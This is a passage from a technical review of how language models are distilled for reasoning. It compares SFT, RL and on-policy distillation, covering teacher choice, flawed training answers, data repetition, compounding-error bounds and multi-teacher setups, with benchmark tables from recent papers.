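In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers trained one model only on rollouts that used common methods and another on the usual data. On MMLU-Pro, the first model used rare methods in 40 correct answers and the second in 108. On MMLU-Pro+, the counts were 21 and 84. Rare methods in the training data therefore do reappear in the student's answers to questions outside mathematics. But MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so if the counts cover the whole test, the difference amounts to only about half a percentage point.

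The paper also models the process mathematically, under strong assumptions. The network has a single attention layer and is trained for a single step. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each with its own method, and the network's output layer already connects every clue in a question to the right answer, so training only has to teach the network which clues to attend to. In the model, RL maximises the exact expected reward over all the correct answers, which lets it learn rare methods as well as common ones. In practice, RL can learn only from the methods it samples.

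The proof guarantees that SFT gives good results on new problems for methods that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers to a question, where $K$ is the number of methods. If the new problems need methods whose share is $1/K$ or less, the model answers at most half of them correctly. Shares add up to one, so at most $\log K$ methods can meet the condition for the guarantee. Drawing more answers from the same source doesn't change the expected shares, so the theory supports balancing a dataset more strongly than enlarging it.

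### Why the strongest model may not be the best teacher

Qwen3-14B was a stronger model than the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B, but less of what it taught carried over to other subjects. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found a similar mismatch between teacher strength and student performance in a much larger search for good training data. They ran more than 1,000 experiments. In most of them, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and changed one step in how they built the dataset. The table compares three teachers by the student's average scores.

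| Teacher | Maths tests, after training on maths | Programming tests, after training on programming |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 71.6 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 27.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 49.0 | 0.5 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although DeepSeek-R1 scores 9 points higher than it on one programming benchmark and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of science and mathematics problems. The programming result for Phi-4-reasoning-plus is so low that a fault in the answer format seems likely.

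QwQ-32B belongs to the same family as the student, so its style may have been easier to learn. The experiment didn't test that explanation, but *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) offers some support. Its method has each candidate teacher rephrase a set of questions, then measures how well the student predicts the wording. The teachers whose rephrasings the student predicted best also trained the best students. Rephrasing a question doesn't require solving it, so the measure reflects how familiar the language is more than how good the reasoning is. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) also cites a study in which a poor match with the learner could cancel out the benefit of more highly rated data.

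The choice of questions mattered even more than the choice of teacher in *OpenThoughts*. Students trained on the best source of programming questions scored 17 points higher on average than those trained on the worst. Using more sources lowered the average score, from 41.3 per cent with the two best programming sources to 36.4 per cent with the best sixteen. Sixteen answers to each of a few questions worked about as well as one answer to each of many, which makes it cheaper to build a large dataset.

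Guha and colleagues then used what they had learned to build a set of 1.2 million examples, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. Their student, OpenThinker3-7B, scored an average of 12.4 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B across twelve benchmarks. Both students had about 7 billion parameters and were trained with SFT but not RL. They started from different Qwen2.5 models, and DeepSeek used fewer examples (800,000), so the choice of data may not explain the whole gap. Still, SFT can clearly achieve more at that size than it did in DeepSeek's model.

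### Wrong answers with useful reasoning

If familiarity matters so much, a wrong answer in a familiar style might teach more than a right one in an unfamiliar style. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with correct solutions written by people, and with both correct and incorrect solutions generated by Gemma-2-27B-IT. The table shows Gemma-2-2B's scores, in per cent, after SFT on each kind. Countdown has no human solutions.

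| Solutions in the training data | MATH500 | GSM8K (school maths) | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, correct | 17 | 29 | – |
| Model, wrong final answer | 19 | 40 | 16 |
| Model, correct final answer | 23 | 38 | 36 |

Training on the model's wrong solutions led to much higher GSM8K scores than training on human-written solutions, and the gap was even larger for Llama-3.1-8B (59 per cent against 39). The difference on MATH500 is only ten problems. The researchers reported the highest test score from each training run, which inflates the results for every method.

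Checking a solution's final answer is a poor way to check its reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the teacher's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten with correct answers and found fundamental flaws in four. In one of those four, two counting mistakes happened to produce the correct total.

This also helps to explain why SFT matched RL on a dataset in which 71 per cent of the answers were wrong. Hou and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to grade a sample of those wrong rollouts, and it rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91 per cent of them. Replacing about 10,000 wrong rollouts with new correct ones barely changed the general reasoning average, which was 43.4 with the replacements and 43.7 without. In *OpenThoughts*, too, no method of filtering out bad answers clearly improved on leaving them in.

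This tolerance has limits. In Countdown, where the student has to find an exact sequence of operations, it gained more than twice as much from correct solutions as from wrong ones. Chandra and colleagues also had the teacher write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. The more of these they added to the training data, the worse the student became, and training on them alone reduced its MATH500 score to 8 per cent. Before training, the student predicted these solutions more easily than the human ones (a loss of 0.59 against 0.86), so familiar text is of little use if its reasoning is bad.

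The researchers tested familiarity directly by having Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions without adding new details. Training on the paraphrases raised the 2-billion-parameter student's score from 17 to 20 per cent and a 9-billion-parameter student's from 30 to 37. But the paraphrases were hardly more predictable than the originals, with a perplexity of 3.87 against 4.00, so clearer explanation may have helped as much as familiar wording.

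A student can learn to give right answers without learning valid reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on school mathematics problems paired with reasoning from unrelated problems still answered 82 per cent of familiar problems correctly, but never wrote a valid chain of reasoning. In models trained on sound reasoning, right answers and valid reasoning nearly always occurred together on familiar problems, but did so less often as the problems got longer. A high score on familiar problems may therefore greatly overstate what a student has learned from a dataset.

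### Repetition or more examples

Developers usually try to collect as many examples as they can. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) held the number of updates at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples. The examples were long chains of thought on mathematics, programming and general requests. The table gives the average score on two years of AIME and on GPQA. Its last column shows how often Olmo3-7B's most probable next token matched the training text.

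| Passes × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens matched (Olmo3-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 75.7 |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 92.2 |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

Training Olmo3-7B on 400 examples for 128 passes gave more than twice the score of a single pass over 51,200 examples. By then the model could predict every token of its training text, which is close to strict memorisation. At least here, memorisation accompanied much better performance on new problems. Too much repetition can lower performance, though. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored highest after eight passes, then lost more than half of its score with further passes.

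Kopiczko and colleagues say they don't know why repetition helps, but part of the benefit probably comes from models learning to finish their answers. Models that had seen each example once finished only 24 per cent of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, while models trained for 32 passes finished about 89 per cent. The Shanghai team had seen models ramble in a similar way early in training and then recover.

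Hou and colleagues found the opposite. With the same amount of computation, repeating a smaller number of rollouts made general reasoning worse. The two studies differ in several ways, but the most likely explanation is the source of the answers. Hou's team drew its best data from a close relative of the student, which could probably imitate those answers after one pass and then gained more from new methods. Long reasoning from a different model takes many passes to learn. A developer might reasonably repeat the data until the student reliably finishes its answers, and then add more examples.

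More examples help only if the teacher is good enough. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, making four times as many updates and spreading them over more examples raised the student's best average chance of solving a problem in several attempts from 55.0 to 66.6 per cent. With the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same change lowered it from 54.0 to 49.5 per cent.

### Examples that are too hard

GRPO learns only from questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* proposes that this accidental filter explains RL's advantage. To test this, its researchers had a model that reads images and text answer each training question eight times. They called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. Then they used SFT to train the model on equal numbers of each kind.

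The task was to name the object in a photograph. For the OOD test, the researchers used ImageNet-R, which shows objects in paintings, sketches and other artistic forms. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent.

| Training examples | Photographs | Artistic versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 |

A model trained on hard examples was as accurate on photographs as one trained on medium examples, but 14 points less accurate on artistic versions. Hard examples also produced the largest gradients, so a few could dominate training. When hard examples made up 5 per cent of the data, accuracy on artistic versions was 3.7 points lower than with none.

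Removing the hard examples was enough for SFT to overtake RL. Over four OOD tests, the model averaged 57.6 per cent after ordinary SFT, 59.5 after RL with GRPO and 61.1 after SFT without the hard examples. (The paper gives 62.1 for the last figure, but its four scores average 61.1.) Removing the hard examples also lowered the score on ordinary photographs by about 2 points. On reasoning problems with answers from a large teacher, SFT on medium examples beat SFT on all examples by 1.4 points, a much smaller gain. The experiments used models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and mostly trained only a small set of added weights.

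*OpenThoughts* raised average scores by 4 to 6 points over a random selection by keeping the programming questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest, or the mathematics questions that drew the longest responses. This seems to contradict the other study, but the two measured difficulty differently, and a question that GPT-4o-mini rates as hard may still be one that the student sometimes solves. The form of the answer also matters. A worked solution to a hard problem shows the model the steps, whereas a bare label for a picture it always gets wrong gives it only the answer, which encourages it to learn a shortcut.

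In distillation, filtering out everything the student fails would also discard much of what it could learn from the teacher. For example, Cai and colleagues widened the range of problems a model could solve by giving it a teacher's solutions to problems at the edge of the model's ability.

### Data built around the student's errors

Another approach is to find the student's errors and write examples that address them. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identified two common errors in mathematics. Models apply a theorem without checking its conditions, for instance using Pythagoras's theorem because the question contains the words "right angle", even when the given angle isn't 90 degrees. They also attach a correct conclusion to the wrong object, such as the wrong angle in a diagram with a circle and a tangent. Ordinary SFT on worked solutions often made these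 errors worse.

To remedy this, they converted the solutions into descriptions of the theorems behind them. Each description covers when the theorem applies, counterexamples, and the role each part of a problem plays. Further examples show how to chain several theorems. The table gives MATH-500 scores in per cent.

| Model | Before training | SFT on worked solutions | SFT on theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
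| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 |

The theorems came from the same training problems as the worked solutions, so extra mathematical content doesn't explain the gain. But the worked solutions were a weak comparison, because they were the human-written answers from the MATH dataset, which had taught Gemma-2-2B less than a model's answers did. The main experiment didn't train a student on a good model's solutions to the same problems, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the theorems. On GSM1K, a test of basic arithmetic, learning theorems improved the Llama and Mistral models by only 1 to 2 points.

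Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, fitted the data to each student. The student first attempted every problem five times. If it got at least three attempts wrong and nearly always gave the same wrong answer, the researchers treated the error as a fixed misconception. If its wrong answers varied, they assumed it had no stable method. If it usually succeeded, they treated the error as an occasional slip. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, then wrote five corrections of one failed attempt, following different instructions for each type of error.

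From the corrections that reached the right answer, the researchers chose the one that the student was most likely to be able to reproduce. They scored each correction by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid x, p)}{n}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $x$ is the problem, $p$ is the correct beginning of the student's attempt, and $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are the tokens of the correction's first eight sentences after the error. Later sentences follow from a corrected start, so they tend to be easy to predict in every candidate and would blur the comparison.

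Controlled runs used the same problems and one correct example for each. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training examples | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own solutions | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| Corrections, chosen at random | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| Corrections, chosen by the score | 79.0 | 80.0 |

For Llama, choosing corrections by score gave a result 2.4 points higher than choosing them at random. Scoring the whole correction instead of the first eight sentences gave 77.3. The instructions to the teacher mattered more than either. When the teacher was told to change as little as possible for every error, the average fell to 72.9, below the result for the teacher's own solutions. Corrections evidently have to suit the error to be better than ordinary answers.

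The advantage was also smaller on harder problems. Four of the five tests contain school-level word problems. On the fifth, MATH, Zhu and colleagues' method scored 46.2 per cent with Llama, below the 48.8 per cent scored by LEMMA, an earlier method that also trains on corrected errors. They suspect that discarding every correction with a wrong answer removes some difficult problems from the training data.

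### Problems that the teacher never solves

In these experiments, better data mostly fixed faults in how a student used its abilities. Varied prompts stopped models from ignoring new rules, repetition taught them to finish their answers, and well-matched solutions made the reasoning easier to learn. In each case, a developer could find or produce examples of the right behaviour, which is harder when neither the teacher nor the student can solve the problem.

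In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, two teacher models had up to 128 attempts at each question. Qwen3-14B never solved 1,784 of the 17,391 questions (10 per cent), and the RL-trained model never solved 2,879 (17 per cent). Qwen3-14B could offer correct answers to more questions but was the worse teacher, which may be why a mixture of the two sometimes worked best.

More attempts by the teacher would recover some of these questions. But if the teacher has no chance of answering a question correctly, a filter that keeps only correct answers will always remove that question from the dataset. The remaining data then over-represents what the teacher already does well.

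Incorrect answers can still be useful training data. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B only on answers that Qwen3-8B had got wrong. After 16 passes over the data, it scored 40.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 29.3 per cent on GPQA, compared with 37.3 and 23.4 per cent after training on correct answers. They suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems and so contained more useful reasoning. A student might combine such reasoning with methods learned elsewhere to solve a problem its teacher got wrong, but the data doesn't show the missing step and SFT doesn't reward the student for finding it.

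A fixed dataset also can't anticipate every mistake the student will make. Zhu and colleagues collected the student's errors before training began, but a student that learns from corrections to those errors will start to make different mistakes.

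## Whether training on the student's own attempts raises the limit

A student trained only on its teacher's text first encounters its own mistakes when it is used. Suppose it drops a minus sign in the third line of a solution. If none of the teacher's solutions contained that error, the student has had no practice in continuing from it, and further mistakes become more likely. This effect, called compounding error, is the practical consequence of exposure bias. On-policy distillation addresses the problem directly, because the teacher scores text that the student wrote.

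### The classical bounds

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis of a learner that imitates an expert's actions, for instance in a driving game. For a language model, each action is a token, and the situation it responds to is the prompt plus everything written so far.

Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the learner departs from the expert's choice at any one step, and $T$ the number of steps. If the learner has that error rate in situations the expert reaches, its expected number of extra mistakes is at most $T^2\epsilon$, because it can go wrong at any of the $T$ steps and a single error can spoil up to $T$ steps. If the learner has the same error rate in situations it reaches by itself, the bound is $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add to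 the total when the expert takes over straight afterwards.

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $T = 100$ and $u = 1$, the bounds are

$$T^2\epsilon = 100^2\times 0.001 = 10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad uT\epsilon = 1\times 100\times 0.001 = 0.1$$

The first bound is a worst case but not an absurd one, since a learner that got every step wrong after its first mistake would make about 4.9 mistakes on average. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, a common length in long reasoning, the first bound allows 100,000 mistakes, more than there are tokens, while the second allows 10.

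The real advantage may be less than hundredfold, because the two bounds define $\epsilon$ on different text. A student with an error rate of 0.001 on its teacher's solutions may have a much higher rate on its own, which on-policy training first has to bring down. The smaller bound also depends on the student being able to recover from mistakes. If one wrong step can ruin everything after it, $u$ can grow as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears. A reasoning model can go back and correct a sum until it submits its answer.

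Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to get a low error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation with its own choice of action, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far. On-policy distillation uses the same approach.

### When length does not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that ordinary imitation can avoid the quadratic growth if it uses the logarithmic loss, as SFT does. They measure error over whole answers instead of single steps. A student is on the teacher's path until its first departure. If the teacher always makes the same choice, the chance that the student's choice ever differs from the teacher's is therefore the same whichever of them is writing. In the example above, that chance is 9.5 per cent. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer,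 a student that leaves the path can lose at most that one point, however many steps follow.

The SFT loss adds up the log-probabilities over an answer, so it controls the probability of the complete answer. For a teacher that always makes the same choice, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{student}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

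$J$ is the expected reward, $R$ the largest total reward, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of different models the student could become. The length $T$ doesn't appear. If every step earns a reward, $R$ grows with the length, but the bound is then linear and not quadratic. The result has conditions, which distillation only partly meets:

| Condition | Whether it holds in distillation |
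|---|---|
| The student can represent the teacher exactly | Seldom, if the student is smaller |
| The student uses the same parameters at every step | Yes, for language models |
| The teacher always makes the same choice | Not if it samples its answers; the error then shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$ |

Under these conditions, no on-policy method can improve on the bound for every kind of student, though one can still help in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a case in which the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but any mistake there is easy to correct on the second move. A learner that practises on its own attempts can learn the correction without learning to imitate the first move. In their experiments, the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task in simulated walking or an Atari game, but it did grow when a model had to close longer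 sequences of brackets, a task that requires a more complex model as the sequence lengthens.

The first condition matters most for a small student. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the length of the answer matters again when the student can't represent its teacher. Even if some parameters would bring the student close to the teacher over whole answers, next-token training can settle on others whose squared distance from the teacher is larger by a factor that grows with the length. In the worst case, this is true of any objective that sums a loss over tokens, even one that trains on the student's own attempts. On-policy distillation normally uses such an objective, so theory doesn't guarantee that it stops errors from compounding when the student is too small.

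### How on-policy distillation works

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The student samples an answer to a training prompt.
2. The teacher reads that answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token receives an advantage, the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.
4. A policy-gradient update raises tokens with a positive advantage and lowers those with a negative one.

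If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is $\log(0.05/0.5) = -2.3$. If the figures are 0.2 and 0.4, it is $+0.69$. With the teacher's probabilities written as $q$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

which is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. The token-level method of Kim and Rush minimises the divergence in the other direction, on a fixed text. There the student pays most for giving too little probability to something the teacher would write, whereas here it pays for writing something the teacher wouldn't. It can therefore settle on one of the teacher's several ways of solving a problem and ignore the rest.

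RL gives one reward for a whole answer, while on-policy distillation scores every token. These scores don't measure correctness. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), the student is asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan and treats the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalise the words that begin this wrong line of thought but barely penalise the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from what the student has already written.

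### Results and costs

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traces the method to DAgger and to two papers from 2023 that applied the idea to language models, Agarwal and colleagues' *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* and Gu and colleagues' *MiniLLM*. It became prominent through the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which compared two ways of continuing from a student that had already trained on a teacher's text:

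| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not stated |
| The same, then RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores than RL for a tenth of the computing time.

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce this. It first used SFT to train Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 answers from QwQ-32B, which brought the model to 60 per cent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent. The company estimated that SFT would have needed about 2 million examples to reach the same score. It also estimated that SFT would have used 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the SFT data already existed, and 30 times as much if a teacher had to write it.

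Those figures depend on an extrapolation, because the company didn't train on 2 million examples. They also leave out the first 400,000 examples, which both routes need. With that stage included, the saving for the whole process is about 3.4 to 4.4 times, based on the company's own counts of arithmetic operations. Neither comparison includes the computation needed to train the teacher, which a developer who wants to go beyond existing models would also have to do.

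These results are also more about training speed than about any limit on what SFT can teach. Thinking Machines Lab notes that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a student of the same size trained by off-policy distillation, scores 86 per cent on AIME 2024. It had a different teacher and an undisclosed number of examples, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that SFT can take a student of this size above 70 per cent.

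### Better teachers that teach nothing

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained students on mathematics with teachers whose training histories they knew. R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B are two of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, and JustRL-1.5B is R1-Distill-1.5B after further RL.

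| Student | Teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Closed more than 80 per cent of the gap to the teacher |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | No improvement |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Fell to about its level before RL |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Fell to about the same level |

R1-Distill-7B scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, but distilling from it did not improve the smaller R1 student and undid the effect of RL on JustRL-1.5B. The two R1 students had trained on the same data, and they apparently gave high probability to much the same continuations of text written by a 1.5-billion-parameter student. On-policy distillation moves a student towards the continuations to which its teacher gives high probability, however well the teacher would do if it wrote the whole answer itself.

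Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher must know something the student hasn't already had the chance to learn, and that the two must reason in compatible ways. They measure compatibility by the overlap between the two models' 16 most probable next tokens. In a successful run, this overlap rose from 72 to 91 per cent, while in failed runs it hardly changed. The rise could be a result of learning as much as its cause, but training only on the shared tokens worked about as well as training on all of the student's top 16, which shows that the shared tokens provide most of the useful signal.

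SFT can bring an incompatible student closer to its teacher. When Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 of its teacher's answers, on-policy distillation went more smoothly and ended at a higher score than when it started from the base model. The student that began with SFT had much more training in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of compatibility. Still, the result suggests that the two kinds of distillation work best together. SFT can teach tokens that the student would never have sampled, and on-policy training can then correct how the student uses them.

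### Teachers that read unfamiliar text

Training on the student's own text gives the student practice in the situations it will meet, but the teacher has to judge text it wouldn't have written. Li and colleagues cut off long student answers at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's reasoning, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher, so the teacher could contribute almost nothing by then. Some of that decline may reflect how little of the solution was left to change.

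Training also worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable in its later stages with limits of 10,000 and 15,000. At the 15,000-token limit, the student's predictions became erratic first at the ends of answers and then progressively earlier. This is a serious concern for agents, whose tasks can run far longer than a mathematics solution.

Bad scores from the teacher don't fully explain the failures. R1-Distill-7B's scores, averaged over each answer, distinguished correct from incorrect student answers about as well as those from JustRL-1.5B, the teacher that worked. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger teacher's scores for individual tokens pull the student in conflicting directions and partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

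### One teacher for both stages

Most developers run SFT before on-policy distillation, and they often use different teachers for the two. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, found that this lowers the result. These are the AIME 2024 scores of Qwen3-8B-Base after both stages:

| Teacher in the SFT stage | Qwen3-32B in the on-policy stage | QwQ-32B in the on-policy stage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.5 | 64.8 |
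| QwQ-32B | 65.0 | 66.5 |

Using the same teacher twice was best in every row and column, and switching lost at most 3.7 points. A 4-billion-parameter student showed the same pattern, though one difference was only 0.4 points. The paper's theorem gives an upper limit on how much changing teachers can bias the updates, but doesn't prove that the change must do harm, so the evidence for harm comes from the experiments. Thinking Machines Lab switched from QwQ-32B to a Qwen3 teacher and still gained 10 points, so a shared teacher is helpful but not required.

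The same paper describes a version of the algorithm that needs less compute. The student writes all its answers before the on-policy stage begins, and the teacher scores them once. With a single teacher throughout, this version reached 69.9 per cent in 30 GPU hours, compared with 68.5 per cent in 120 hours for the standard method. The student evidently changes so little during this stage that its early answers remain useful for training. This version is more sensitive to a change of teacher, though, and switching from Qwen3-32B to QwQ-32B lowered its score by 6.8 points.

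A follow-up paper, *Lightning OPD 2.0* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026), traces much of the harm to style. A new teacher may give low probability to "wait" or "alternatively" wherever they occur, so the student receives thousands of small penalties unrelated to the mathematics. The researchers estimated these habitual differences from other answers and subtracted them from the scores. With a stronger but mismatched teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 48.3 per cent on three mathematics tests before the on-policy stage, 48.6 after the uncorrected version and 51.7 after the corrected one. In the first paper, the same student had reached 55.4 with the weaker teacher that wrote its SFT data. The two papers' test settings differ slightly, but the correction seems to recover only part of the loss.

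### Small students that never finish

*Solving Without Stopping* (September 2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into three smaller Qwen3 models, both with and without long reasoning ("thinking"), to measure how much small students can gain. The thinking students first learned the format from short solutions by another model. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests, in per cent. "Many attempts" means that at least one of 32 or 48 attempts was right.

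| Student | One attempt, before | Many attempts, before | One attempt, after | Teacher, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no thinking | 42.7 | 73.6 | 54.9 | 59.5 |
| 1.7B, no thinking | 29.4 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 59.5 |
| 0.6B, no thinking | 4.8 | 51.2 | 32.8 | 59.5 |
| 4B, thinking | 53.2 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 85.7 |
| 1.7B, thinking | 35.8 | 66.4 | 39.2 | 85.7 |
| 0.6B, thinking | 23.8 | 59.1 | 29.4 | 85.7 |

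In all 27 combinations of student, test and training route, the student's single-attempt score after distillation stayed below its many-attempt score before distillation. The researchers call this a ceiling, by analogy with Yue and colleagues' finding for RL. The test is weak in two cases. Without thinking, the teacher's single-attempt score (59.5) is below the many-attempt scores that the 4B and 1.7B students had before distillation, so even a perfect copy of the teacher would have stayed under the ceiling.

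Better evidence comes from which problems produced the gain. Problems that a student had never solved before distillation contributed at most an eighth of its improvement, so on-policy distillation mostly made students more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. One notable exception was the 4B thinking student, which could solve 40 per cent of the AIME 2026 problems within 48 attempts before distillation and 70 per cent after it, an increase of nine problems. Distillation can evidently widen the range of problems a student can solve if the teacher is much stronger and the student is large enough.

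The students also stayed below their teacher, and smaller students fell further below. In thinking mode, much of this shortfall came from answers that never ended, though a capacity limit would also make smaller students fall further short. At the sixth training step, students of all sizes largely stopped closing their reasoning. After distillation, 58 per cent of the 0.6B student's attempts contained no answer, up from 33 per cent before. The correct value often appeared early in the unfinished text, but the student kept writing.

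This fault persists because the algorithm can reinforce the marker that ends the reasoning only where the student produces it. When the 4B student ended its reasoning, it had a correct answer about half the time, and training preserved many of those endings. The 0.6B student had a correct answer only 4 per cent of the time when it ended its reasoning, and training removed nearly all of its endings. In a typical answer that ran on to the length limit, the teacher never gave the marker a probability above about one in ten million, so the student received no signal that it should have stopped earlier.

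To teach the students to finish their answers, the researchers first used SFT on 1,524 complete solutions from the teacher. After on-policy distillation, the two smaller students still never finished an answer in the tests, but 1,524 solutions is a small dataset for SFT on long reasoning.

### The limits that remain

On-policy training gives the student practice in situations that follow from its own mistakes, including new mistakes that appear as it improves. It should also reduce forgetting, because it keeps the student close to text it already writes. But the developer still chooses the prompts, so a student that practises only on mathematics gets no practice with the mistakes it would make in contract law.

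The teacher's ability also remains a limit. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and every advantage is then zero, even on questions the teacher gets wrong. A student can beat its teacher during training, as one did at bug fixing, but the objective doesn't reward staying ahead. The method doesn't overcome the limited capacity of a student that is too small, and this form of it can't use a teacher that returns only text, because it needs the teacher's probabilities.

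### Several teachers for one student

If one teacher's ability limits the student, a developer can use several teachers. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the developer makes copies of one model and trains each, usually with RL, to specialise in a field such as mathematics, programming or safety. A single student then answers prompts from all the fields, and the specialist in each prompt's field scores the answer.

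The method spread quickly in 2026. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each, *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Since only one specialist scores each answer, adding specialists doesn't increase the compute needed for scoring. The Solar developers kept one specialist at a time on the GPUs and swapped in the others from ordinary memory. They rejected SFT on the specialists' answers because of compounding error, which they expected to be worst in a model that has to work across every field.

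This arrangement suits on-policy distillation unusually well. The specialists descend from the same model as the student, so they should reason in compatible ways, and their extra training has given them something new to teach. JustRL-1.5B had both advantages when it succeeded as a teacher. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) branches every specialist from the student itself because, as Li and colleagues explain, the student can make less use of the teacher's scores when the two models favour different next tokens. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) goes further and creates the student by combining the specialists' parameters before distillation begins.

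The student can be better overall than any of its teachers, because each teacher is a specialist that is weak outside its own field. Within a field, the student's target is still the specialist's performance. The student is also usually as large as its teachers, so this method combines abilities that RL has already produced rather than compressing them into a smaller model.

### Adding a reward

Rewarding correct answers could push the student past its teacher. The simplest approach is to add the RL loss to the distillation loss. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, found that this improved the student's performance at first, but performance then declined. With distillation alone, the student improved quickly and then levelled off, and sampling more answers to each question barely helped. With RL alone, it improved slowly but kept improving.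 They suggest that distillation pulls the student to a point near the teacher from which the reward can no longer move it.

Their alternative lets the reward decide whether an answer should become more likely, and uses the teacher only to decide which of its tokens matter most. Distilled RL multiplies GRPO's advantage $A$ by a separate weight for each token:

$$w_t=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\rho_t}{(\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_n)^{1/n}} & \text{if } A>0\\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } A\le 0\end{cases}$$

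Here $\rho_t$ is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's, with extreme values cut off, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Take a correct answer of three tokens with ratios of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is 0.2, and dividing each ratio by it gives weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. The teacher gives all three tokens a lower probability than the student does, as a teacher from another model family often would. Dividing by the mean removes this overall gap but keeps the relative differences between the tokens. Wrong answers get the ordinary RL penalty, because the same weighting would put the largest penalties on the tokens that the teacher rates most likely relative to the student.

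The table shows average scores on ten mathematics benchmarks, with an RL-trained Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

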